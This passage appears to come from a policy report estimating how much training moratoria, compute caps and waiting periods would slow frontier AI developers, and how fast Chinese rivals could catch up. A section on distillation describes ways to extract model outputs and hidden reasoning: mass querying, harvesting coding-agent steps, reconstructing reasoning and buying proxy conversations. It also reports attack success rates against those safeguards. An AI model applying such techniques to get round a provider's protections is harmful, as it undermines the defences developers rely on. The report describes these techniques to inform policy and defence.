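The effect of a ban on large training runs depends partly on how much compute those runs take, which laboratories don't routinely publish. The most useful figure comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which assumes in one calculation that training takes a tenth of a laboratory's research and development compute and experiments take the rest. This assumption is based on an analysis by Josh You of Epoch AI, who found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. His analysis covers one company in one year, before most laboratories did much large-scale reinforcement learning, so the share may well have changed.

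Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to disclose how they divide their compute and have an auditor check the figures. They include a sample disclosure to illustrate the format, but it doesn't describe a real company. In the sample, 64 percent of compute goes to research that makes models more capable, including training and experiments. Serving customers takes 19 percent, misuse monitoring and other research take 4 percent each, and 7 percent sits idle.

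If final training runs use only about a tenth of compute, banning them would barely speed up other research. Moving that tenth to experiments would give them about 11 percent more compute. Interviews and surveys of AI researchers suggest that ten times more compute for experiments produces about 2.5 times more research effort. At that rate, 11 percent more compute would produce about 4 percent more research effort.

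A developer that can't do its final training run may lose more than a tenth of its progress. That run turns a year of small discoveries into a model people can use, and without it the discoveries accumulate without producing one.

### Six weeks without pretraining

Lifland reports a median estimate of two to three days for Anthropic's delay. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's simulations, in which research continues while pretraining is on hold. Two to three days out of 42 is 5 to 7 percent, so c, the share of progress that continues, is about 0.94.

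The effect is probably so small partly because of how the group's AI Futures Model represents progress. In its standard form, the model multiplies all the compute a developer has ever spent on training by the efficiency of its current methods. Six weeks without pretraining barely changes the total compute, and research continues to raise efficiency. But the multiplication applies each new method's efficiency gain to all past training, when a developer actually has to train again to benefit from a new method. The standard form therefore makes progress look less dependent on new runs than it is. Lifland also thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

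The estimate also differs slightly from D, the delay on the day the pause ends, because Lifland counts how far a later milestone slips, after the developer has resumed pretraining with better methods than it had in November. A developer could be a week behind in January but lose only three days in the long run, so 0.94 is probably too high for the six weeks themselves.

Applying 0.94 to a long moratorium would be a bigger mistake. A six-week delay postpones one run, whereas a year without pretraining removes models on which the developer would have built its next ones. Using 0.94 ignores that loss, and so puts a developer that did no pretraining for twelve months only about three weeks behind.

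Lifland and his colleagues want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then negotiate an international slowdown. They also prefer a cap on research compute to the rules that Amodei favours, which would block particular models until safety improves. A low estimate of how much a pretraining delay would slow progress helps their case for stronger measures. Still, whatever one thinks of their politics, most research should continue if nine tenths of research compute keeps running for six weeks.

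### A year under a fixed ceiling

For a longer ban on runs above a certain size, c depends mostly on how fast methods improve. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year. They infer this from the time horizon, a measure of progress used by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. They start with rough figures for how fast time horizons and training compute have grown, and for how much time horizons lengthen when compute increases. They attribute the growth that compute can't explain to better methods, including better post-training.

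The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from about 1.9 to 37 times a year. The central figure closely matches an earlier estimate for language models by Anson Ho and others, but some users of the AI Futures Model put today's rate closer to ten times a year.

These rates imply a value for c that none of the authors gives. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute in frontier training runs grows four to five times a year. At 4.5 times for compute and 3.5 times for methods, effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) normally rises about sixteenfold a year. Under a ceiling at the present size it rises only 3.5-fold. Each doubling of effective compute brings a roughly equal step of progress, so the comparison has to use logarithms:

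**c = log 3.5 / (log 3.5 + log 4.5) ≈ 0.45**

Twelve months after stopping large training runs, a developer is six or seven months behind where it would have been. If methods improve tenfold a year, the share of progress that continues (c) is about 0.6. At the ends of the 95 percent interval, c is about 0.3 and 0.7.

All these values assume that the ceiling starts at the size the developer has already reached. A higher ceiling leaves some room to grow. The values also assume that methods keep improving at their normal rate, which is doubtful if the moratorium restricts experiments as well.

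### When experiments need compute too

Whitfill and colleagues built their model on the assumption that compute limits research. Y is the time horizon, C is the compute for training, E is the compute for experiments, and A is the efficiency of the methods. The model consists of two equations:

**Y = F(A × C)**

**growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β**

In the equation for Y, the function F turns effective compute into a time horizon. In the equation for A, more experiments make methods improve faster, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The positive numbers λ and β set the strength of these two effects.

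If E stopped growing, methods would go on improving, but more and more slowly, because the good ideas would get rarer and nothing would compensate. For a steady rate of improvement, E^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. The growth rate of A is then λ/β times the growth rate of E. Suppose that compute for training and compute for experiments both grow at the same rate, g, and that one percent more effective compute always lengthens the time horizon by γ percent. Then

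**growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g**

Everything on the right side of the equation except g is constant, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. For the moratorium, this means c is 0.5. An appendix extends the model so that methods also depend on the number of researchers. If staff grows at OpenAI's rate, halving the growth of compute slows progress by about 45 percent, which makes c about 0.55.

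The result requires γ to be constant. The paper tests this assumption on two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods, so differences in their time horizons should come from compute. If γ is constant, each family should follow a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales, and the lines should have the same slope.

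A single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation within the groups of data points. It explained 95 percent after the authors corrected for the large Llama models, which had little training data for their size. The models covered about four orders of magnitude of compute. But the authors don't consider the test decisive. They inferred many of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and the lines flattened somewhat at the top.

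The same chart offers thin, indirect evidence that methods that work at small scale also work at large scale. If a better method multiplies the value of compute by the same factor at every size, families with different methods should give parallel lines, and the lines were roughly parallel. There are known exceptions. The advantage of the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, over older recurrent designs grew as models got larger, so small tests would have understated it. If the ceiling on training runs were set at the present frontier, developers could still try each method at full size. Doubts about whether small-scale results hold at larger scale matter more for a much lower ceiling or a ban on all pretraining.

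Whitfill and his co-authors forecast what happens if money or chips run short, and their note doesn't argue for a moratorium. OpenAI's spending plans imply that the growth of its compute will slow from about 2028. With that slowdown, they project that models will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80 percent of the time seven years later than the simple trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth slows. A moratorium that restrained compute growth for a long time would also delay harder milestones more than easier ones.

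#### Ten times less compute

A company that suddenly lost most of its compute would be in a different position from one whose compute grew more slowly. Simulations of a sudden loss, run with a modified AI Futures Model, cut the developer's compute for experiments, AI assistants and final training runs to a tenth and keep it there. In the modified model, a new method raises the value only of compute that the developer uses after discovering it, which corrects the flaw in the standard version.

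Progress at first slows tenfold, because the developer now adds training at a tenth of the old rate. It then partly recovers, since research continues and each remaining FLOP becomes more useful. The slowdown in the long run, N, is

**N = 10^w × m^(1 − w)**

Here m is the factor by which the cut reduces research effort, and w is between 0 and 1. If better methods are extremely hard to find, w is close to 1 and progress stays ten times slower. The easier they are to find, the closer w is to 0 and the closer the slowdown is to m. The interviews and surveys give an m of 2.5, so the slowdown N must be between 2.5 and 10.

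In the simulations, progress slows by a median factor of about 6, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. The share of progress that continues, c, is therefore about 0.17, and probably between 0.13 and 0.29. If compute is cut two years before AI can fully automate coding, the median slowdown is closer to 5. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* cites a similar estimate from the AI Futures Project for increasing compute, in which ten times more compute speeds up progress about fivefold once AI is improving itself.

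Both sides of the comparison hold compute constant after the cut, but a real developer without a moratorium would keep buying chips, so the true c for such a cut is probably lower than 0.17. The estimate also depends on how the model treats past training, and the standard form of the model would have put c at about 0.5 or higher. The modified version seems more realistic to me in principle, since retraining last year's models would take compute, but no company has gone through a cut that could test it.

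### What AI assistants add

These compute-based models give little weight to labour, whether human or artificial. The best evidence that labour matters comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic looking at internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

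If that guess is right, AI assistance accounts for about 0.7 of the 1.9, and Anthropic would work at roughly 60 percent of its present speed without it. So c would be roughly 0.6 under a rule that only banned AI from AI research. A moratorium on training alone would leave the assistants in place but hold them at their present level, while a developer without a moratorium would get better ones every few months. This difference would lower c more the longer the pause lasted.

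METR's finding is hard to reconcile with a model in which progress can speed up only if compute grows faster. It doesn't refute the model, because METR ruled out only training compute as the explanation, and Anthropic's compute for experiments may have grown faster than before. Outsiders can't easily check the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and the benchmark index is Anthropic's own. The estimate also concerns "well specified tasks", as the Associated Press noted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and models may be improving more slowly at vaguer work.

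Another METR finding fits the view that compute limits research. The Indian Express reports that employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive. People tend to overestimate such gains, but even if the staff were only four times as productive, their output would have grown much more than the pace of model improvement. A shortage of compute for experiments could explain the difference, and so could a shortage of good ideas. METR, however, saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead.

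Opinion outside Anthropic is divided. Naam calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas think that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to advance AI research as it has just advanced mathematics, where persistence at great speed proved very valuable. If Patel is right, a developer with existing AI models and little compute could sustain faster progress than the compute-based models predict.

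### Run ceilings, research caps and waiting periods

The table compares the estimates. For rules without an end date, c is instead the developer's average pace as a fraction of its normal pace, B / (B + D), where B is the number of months a milestone would normally take and D is the number of months the rule adds. For the waiting periods and the 15 percent cap, B is 36 months, the assumed time until AI can do nearly all white-collar work.

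| Rule | Estimated effect | Basis | Implied c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days | Lifland | 0.94 |
| 14-day waiting period | 4 weeks | Lifland | 0.98 |
| 60–90-day waiting period | 3.5–5 months | Lifland | 0.88–0.91 |
| Capabilities research limited to 15 percent of compute | About a year | Larsen and Dean | 0.75 |
| Research compute grows half as fast | Progress half as fast | Whitfill and colleagues | 0.5–0.55 |
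| Runs limited to their present size for a year | 6–7 months | Growth rates of compute and methods | 0.45 (0.3–0.7) |
| Research compute cut to a tenth | Progress 5–6 times slower | Modified AI Futures Model | 0.17–0.2 |

If the milestone is only 18 months away, the same delays imply a c of 0.95 for the short waiting period, about 0.8 for the long one and 0.6 for the cap. The critics' prediction that AI would not slow down is therefore nearly right for a brief halt to pretraining or a two-week waiting period, but inaccurate for a rule that takes away most of a laboratory's research compute.

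#### Caps on research compute

A cap on total research compute limits experiments that a ceiling on individual training runs would still allow. The Effective Altruism Forum post *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* therefore proposes a hard cap on total research compute as the main restriction, with a progressive tax below it and a ceiling on individual runs only as a backstop against evasion.

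How much such a cap lowers c depends on whether it limits the amount of compute used for research or the share. Larsen and Dean propose limiting the share. In their made-up example, a 15 percent cap cuts a company's capabilities research from 64 percent of its compute to 15 percent, a little under a quarter of what it was. But the company can keep buying chips. If its total compute triples every year, which is about how fast compute for experiments has been growing, its research compute returns to the old amount in about 16 months. After that, research compute grows as fast as before but stays more than a year behind where it would have been without the cap. This is reasonably close to Larsen and Dean's rough estimate of a one-year delay.

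ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that an American company that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than one might expect, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute. But a company can't grow out of a fixed limit on the amount of compute, and c keeps falling for as long as the limit holds.

Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely not enough to prevent AI from taking over, and they want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

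The AI Futures Project has also proposed minimum shares of compute for other uses, such as 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies would have to publish. That would leave 5 percent for making models more capable. The group assumes that the safety research would help capabilities about as much as another 5 percent would, so some capabilities progress would continue even under a rule this strict.

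#### Waiting periods

A waiting period doesn't limit compute at all. It keeps a developer from using its newest model to build the next one, so it lowers c only as far as better assistants would have sped up research. The idea answers a worry that is now widespread inside the companies. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier developers have signed a letter asking for tools to pace automated AI development, according to Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*

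The 14-day wait recurs with every new model, so the delays add up. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. With a wait after each, its researchers would have spent about a third of those four months using an older assistant when a newer one was already trained.

Lifland estimates that adopting the 14-day wait throughout would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants to see in law, would delay them by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. These estimates are medians of wide distributions. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes, generously by Lifland's own account, that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Amodei's proposal covers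 only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer that improved its models in small steps might rarely have to wait.

The AI Futures Project earlier suggested a much longer wait, under which companies could use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Compared with minimum shares of compute, it expects this rule to allow faster progress at first and slower progress later, when the newest models would contribute most to research. A limit on compute delays progress mostly at the start, but the group would prefer the delay to come later because it thinks the danger is greater then and more capable models could help with safety research.

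The choice between these rules therefore depends partly on how much one expects AI to speed up its own development. Someone who agrees with Naam should expect a waiting period to change very little. They should expect a limit on compute to matter more, since AI assistants could not make up for the lost experiments. The AI Futures Project sees a political advantage in this, because sceptics have less reason to oppose a waiting period that they think would have almost no downside.

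## Whether developers outside a moratorium catch up and overtake

The pace kept, c, describes only the developers that pause. Even if they stop making progress, the frontier advances again once an outsider passes them. How soon that happens depends on how far behind the outsider starts (L) and how fast it progresses (s). If one American company pauses, the nearest outsider is another American company, at most a few months behind. If all the American companies pause, the nearest outsider is probably a Chinese company about seven months behind, which gets some of its speed from following the companies that have just stopped.

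### When one American company stops

American laboratories scored close together in late 2025 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November. Six days later Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 in August, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 in December. The uncertainty around these scores is larger than most of the differences between them. A year later Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis index and Google was third, so no laboratory had kept its lead.

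If the leader pauses when its nearest rival is L months behind, the rival draws level after L / (s − c) months, where s is the rival's speed and c is the paused company's. With a two-month lead, s at 1, and a ceiling on training runs that leaves c at 0.45, this takes about three and a half months. After a year the frontier is two months late, and the company that paused is four to five months behind its rival. If a company other than the leader pauses, the frontier is not delayed. Raymond's prediction is nearly right for a long pause by one company, because the frontier hardly slows and the order of the companies changes.

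### How far behind Chinese developers are

According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In December 2025, for example, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored roughly what OpenAI's o4-mini had scored in April.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, defines the backward-looking gap as how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. In the delay formula, L is the backward-looking gap and L/s is the forward-looking gap, where s is the follower's speed relative to the frontier's normal speed. A rival seven months behind that works at half the frontier's normal speed needs 14 months to catch up, so "seven months behind" doesn't mean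 that China would catch up seven months after US developers stopped.

Other estimates of the gap range from about four months to ten. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, puts leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire cites a joint American and British government assessment that Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, was about six months behind in cyber capabilities. Moonshot claimed that K3 was comparable to the best American models.

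Public tests probably make the gap look too small. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on tests with published questions but eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He suspects that Chinese laboratories train their models to do well on the published tests, possibly without meaning to.

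Release dates may also understate the American lead. Epoch dates a model by its public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the gap. That figure is one writer's guess, though Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos until June 2026 suggests that release dates do understate the lead.

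By late November 2026 the gap seemed to be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that it could reach nine months, and that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Part of the difference arises because Chinese models do slightly worse on tests recently added to the index. Seven months still seems a fair central value for L, but nine or ten is quite possible.

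### What a follower gains from the leader

The current gap between American and Chinese models depends partly on American progress. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the gap to estimate is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a part that comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States.

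Distillation is the most discussed American contribution. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers and as much of the reasoning as it can get, and trains its own model to imitate them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that the developer can choose questions that target particular skills.

Copying saves compute because a follower doesn't have to repeat the leader's trial and error. In reinforcement learning, most of a model's attempts teach it little, but a follower can train directly on the leader's successful ones. American companies now use more than half their computing resources for techniques such as reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In one case the newspaper describes, a small DeepSeek model learned from 800,000 examples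 produced by the company's most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

Anthropic says that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, including 151 million collected by Alibaba in a campaign aimed at software engineering and long tasks. Anthropic is an interested party, and several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. Much of the distillation in China also has little to do with frontier models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which describe companies and universities training small, cheap models for particular jobs.

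A follower also learns which methods work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* mentions that methods can spread through gossip, through researchers changing employers, and through outsiders reconstructing them from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Sometimes a follower only needs to know that something can be done. In AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a source says that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars.

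Waiting also makes training materials cheaper. Frontier laboratories pay a premium for new datasets and reinforcement learning environments, which the sellers often offer more widely a few months later. In a hypothetical example from ChinaTalk, one of two identical laboratories waits and buys the same materials for a tenth of the price. It gets the same training results and can spend the savings on something else. Spies can also steal research secrets or a model's weights, which would save the follower still more.

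### Where the estimate of 13 months comes from

The most widely used estimate of how much time developers save by following the leaders comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. As ChinaTalk summarises it, the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Past trends suggest that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. Distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch measures.

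The sixteenfold yearly growth in effective compute used above to estimate c allows a rough check on the 13 months. At that rate, a developer with the same methods and a sixteenth of the compute should be about 12 months behind. But if methods improve tenfold a year, as some forecasters think, effective compute grows 45-fold a year and the gap shrinks to less than nine months. A follower with nobody to learn from, though, would probably also have worse methods, which would lengthen the gap.

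The estimate of 6.5 months is less certain. It corresponds to a fourfold increase in compute, and 80,000 Hours says that distillation is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. But the Institute had little evidence to calibrate the figure, and some of that evidence came from DeepSeek's experiments distilling its own R1 model. DeepSeek could see R1's full reasoning, whereas American companies now hide their models' full reasoning. A small model far below its teacher also has more to gain than a large one only a few months behind.

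The agreement with Epoch's seven months isn't strong confirmation either. If the true gap is nine months, following can account for only about four of the 13 months. ChinaTalk's author thinks following is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, because it includes more than distillation. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, though he starts from a gap of three to six months. The gain from following could plausibly be three to eight months.

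The engineer Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that developers mostly use distilled data to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, and that the large gains come from the reinforcement learning itself. Chinese experts could write the preparatory data, he says, but copying a model is cheaper and easier. His own company, Zyphra, also uses distilled data this way. If he is right, Chinese developers would lose less if a moratorium stopped American developers, but they would still need a lot of compute for reinforcement learning.

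### How fast the follower goes after the leader stops

Suppose American companies pause for twelve months and make no progress (c = 0), and their lead over Chinese developers, L, is seven months at the start. If Chinese developers advance at the frontier's normal speed, they catch up after seven months and end the pause five months ahead. The frontier is then seven months later than it would have been without the pause. If they advance at half that speed, they close six months of the gap, so the Americans still lead by one month and the frontier is twelve months late.

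Losing the leader sets Chinese developers back some months once, but doesn't halve their speed for good. Following seems to account for half of China's position, but this describes how far China has come rather than how fast it is moving, so it doesn't justify choosing s = 0.5. A country that always stayed 13 months behind the frontier would be moving exactly as fast as the frontier.

Chinese developers would also not lose those months immediately. They could still copy the existing American models and use the methods behind them, so for a while they could advance about as fast as before. They would slow down as they approached the American level, because beyond it they would have to find new methods themselves.

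Their speed from that point can be estimated roughly. The surveys of AI researchers mentioned earlier imply that having a sixteenth of the compute for experiments cuts research effort to about a third. Methods would then improve about a third as fast as at the frontier. If Chinese training compute kept growing at the frontier's usual rate, s would be about 0.7. If export controls stopped that growth, s would be about 0.15. Both values were calculated for this report and ignore any help from AI assistants.

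| Chinese developers during the year | Average s | Delay D | Ahead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed throughout | 1 | 7 months | China by 5 months |
| Normal speed until level, then 0.7 | 0.88 | 8.5 months | China by 3.5 months |
| Normal speed until level, then 0.15 | 0.65 | 11 months | China by less than a month |
| Half speed throughout | 0.5 | 12 months | United States by 1 month |

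The third row probably overstates China's progress, because a developer whose compute had stopped growing would struggle to catch up at normal speed.

The Americans do better if the moratorium lets them keep working. Under a ceiling on training runs that leaves c at 0.45, they make more than five months' worth of normal progress in a year. A rival at normal speed would end the year slightly behind them and overtake them in the thirteenth month if the ceiling stayed in place. The one-year result fits ChinaTalk's conclusion that limits on American laboratories would cut a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it. After two years under the same ceiling, the rival would be about six months ahead.

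#### Evidence for a faster rival

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla calculates that the length of the tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most leading open models are Chinese, so these figures imply an s of about 1.4. Mozilla also puts the gap between open and closed models at 4.4 months. On these figures, a twelve-month American pause would not delay the frontier, because the outsiders would end the year slightly beyond where the Americans would otherwise have been.

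But Mozilla measured this speed while open models had closed ones to follow, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if the leaders stopped. If open models did improve at 1.4 times the leaders' speed, they would close the whole gap in about eleven months. Chinese models have at times gained on American ones, as the British estimates show, but in Epoch's data they have never been less than four months behind. By November the gap seemed to be widening again. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy.

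*China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese laboratories to a water-skier, who can sometimes go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. This comparison works only while American laboratories keep advancing. A skier sinks when the boat stops, but Chinese laboratories could still make progress through their own research. DeepSeek, for example, developed multi-head latent attention, which makes models more efficient.

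Some Chinese developers already want to depend less on American models. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Information reported that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost gave another reason, that copying Claude can narrow the gap but makes it hard to surpass the original. A company like ByteDance might therefore be the best outsider at the end of a long pause even if another company was closest at the start, since L and s need not belong to the same developer.

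### What blocking distillation would change

American companies began to restrict distillation seriously in the second half of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and use automated classifiers to flag attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for requests that its models refuse, so distillers pay for failed attempts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but may cost the company 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. It expects attackers to find ways around the measures.

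OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a test in which automated attackers tried to recover a model's hidden reasoning about an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. No outsider has confirmed either company's figures. OpenAI's test also covers only hidden reasoning, and a follower can learn from a model's visible output.

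A developer who uses Claude as a coding agent through its programming interface sees each step it takes, such as editing a file or running a test, because most of these steps run on the developer's own machine. A Chinese laboratory can collect the steps, keep those that led to working code and then apply its own reinforcement learning. ChinaTalk reports that researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and that models trained on these reconstructions improved dramatically. Chinese developers seem to have copied most in coding, where they also seem closest to the frontier, and coding is the skill that AI research needs most.

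A developer trying to catch up can train on an American model's outputs, a practice called distillation, without querying the model itself. Grey-market resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers direct distillation attacks simple enough to stop but purchases of other people's conversations much harder to stop. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil.

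An estimate of the delay should count the benefit of these defences only once. If they work for long enough before a moratorium begins, L grows from seven months towards 13. But by then Chinese developers will have stopped depending on American outputs, so an American pause will slow them less and s will stay close to 1. A calculation that uses an L of 13 and also lowers s for the loss of distillation overstates the delay.

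### Chips and export controls

Once there is little left to copy, chips become the main limit on s. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. China relies on foreign hardware because it can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds, and can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. By the end of 2027, about two-thirds of its AI computing power will come from American chips. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally, get others through smugglers, and rent the largest share in foreign data centres.

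The American government therefore has considerable influence over s. In November 2026 it tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies, and Reuters reported that Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. The threat of controls has worked before. When Malaysia began to require export permits under American pressure, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends closing the remaining gaps in chip controls and acting against distillation to give the United States more time to manage the risks of automated AI research.

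A moratorium without such controls could instead help Chinese developers catch up. American laboratories would need fewer chips for training, so Nvidia would look for other buyers, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, already wants to sell more to China. Bloomberg reported that Asian data centres had spare capacity after the rules on renting changed. If a government lifted those rules during a pause, Chinese developers could expand quickly by renting that capacity.

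Controls are also better at slowing a whole industry than at stopping one project. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes this point to explain why China still produces competitive models. A country short of chips can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers, but it may still be able to gather enough chips for one large training run.

Beijing could go further and pool the chips of several companies. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that progress depends on the compute concentrated in a single project, so China could catch up or even lead if it concentrated its chips better than the Americans did. If four American laboratories split 16 units of compute equally and a pooled Chinese project has one unit, each American laboratory has only four times as much compute as the Chinese project. At the Institute's rate, a fourfold advantage gives a lead of about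 six and a half months, half the lead from a sixteenfold advantage. An American moratorium might give Beijing both a reason and the time to try this, though fiercely competitive companies would not find it easy to merge their research.

China's own chips are improving as well. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap but still faced major bottlenecks. DeepSeek has been moving its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. The longer a moratorium lasts, the less safe it is to assume that Chinese compute will stay scarce.

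### Customers, money and staff

An outsider could also speed up because the others have stopped. At the Institute's rate, each doubling of compute moves a developer ahead by about three months. To cancel the seven-month delay from a year-long American pause, Chinese developers would need about four and a half times as much compute as they would otherwise have had, and they would need it early in the year.

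Revenue could pay for part of that. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, so if a tenth of the two American companies' business moved to them, their revenue would roughly double. But they couldn't easily use the money to buy chips while export controls remained in place. ChinaTalk also doubts that much of the revenue American companies lost would go to Chinese ones.

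Customers had a reason to look for alternatives in June 2026, when the Trump administration barred non-Americans from using Claude Fable 5 and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. A day later Zhipu announced GLM 5.2, which cost less than a tenth as much to run. By Mozilla's count, seven of the ten most used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace that directs developers' requests to hundreds of models, were Chinese. But heavy use of a cheap model brings in little money, and in mid-2025 closed models took 96 percent of the revenue on OpenRouter. A moratorium on training would leave existing American models on sale, so customers would have less reason to switch than they had in June, at least until Chinese models became better.

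Money and chips would move more easily between American companies. 80,000 Hours reports that Amazon doesn't expect to have enough computing power to meet demand this year or next, so other companies would quickly take any chips that a paused laboratory gave up. If one of four equal laboratories stopped and the other three divided its chips equally, each would have a third more compute, equivalent to a little over a month of progress. That would cut a two-month delay to less than one month. In practice, a paused laboratory would probably keep most of its chips to serve its customers.

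Staff could also leave and take knowledge of unpublished methods with them, which would help a rival more than their labour alone. A researcher who wants to train frontier models can move from Anthropic to OpenAI without changing cities, but would have to go abroad if every American laboratory had to stop. Some might, since more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and a growing number already stay there to work. No pause so far has lasted long enough to show how many would leave.

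## Whether frontier training could continue in secret

Under an American moratorium, Chinese developers could keep training openly, but a developer covered by the moratorium would have to train in secret. The better its chance of escaping detection, the more cheating can raise c, the pace that a paused developer keeps up. A government looking for a training run of today's frontier size would probably find it. A determined state could hide a smaller project for much longer, and small research experiments are almost impossible to find.

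### Two views of how visible training is

John Villasenor, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, argued in 2023, soon after the open letter, that violations of an American moratorium would be "nearly impossible to detect" unless a whistleblower came forward. He wrote that the government would have to rely on companies and universities to report on themselves, because it lacks the staff and technical means to check them and would not raid their offices. Even listing who must report would be difficult. He contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, which require uranium and centrifuges that are scarce, hard to handle and have few other uses, whereas anyone can get data and computing power and use them for many lawful purposes.

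*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book that calls for a worldwide halt, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues the opposite. It claims that governments could probably find and monitor every data centre that matters, as long as a cutting-edge model takes more than 100,000 chips to train. The largest AI data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips, and each chip uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a site uses as much as a small city. Such a site needs large power lines, and its heat shows up in infrared images. There may also be only hundreds or low thousands of people able to improve AI methods.

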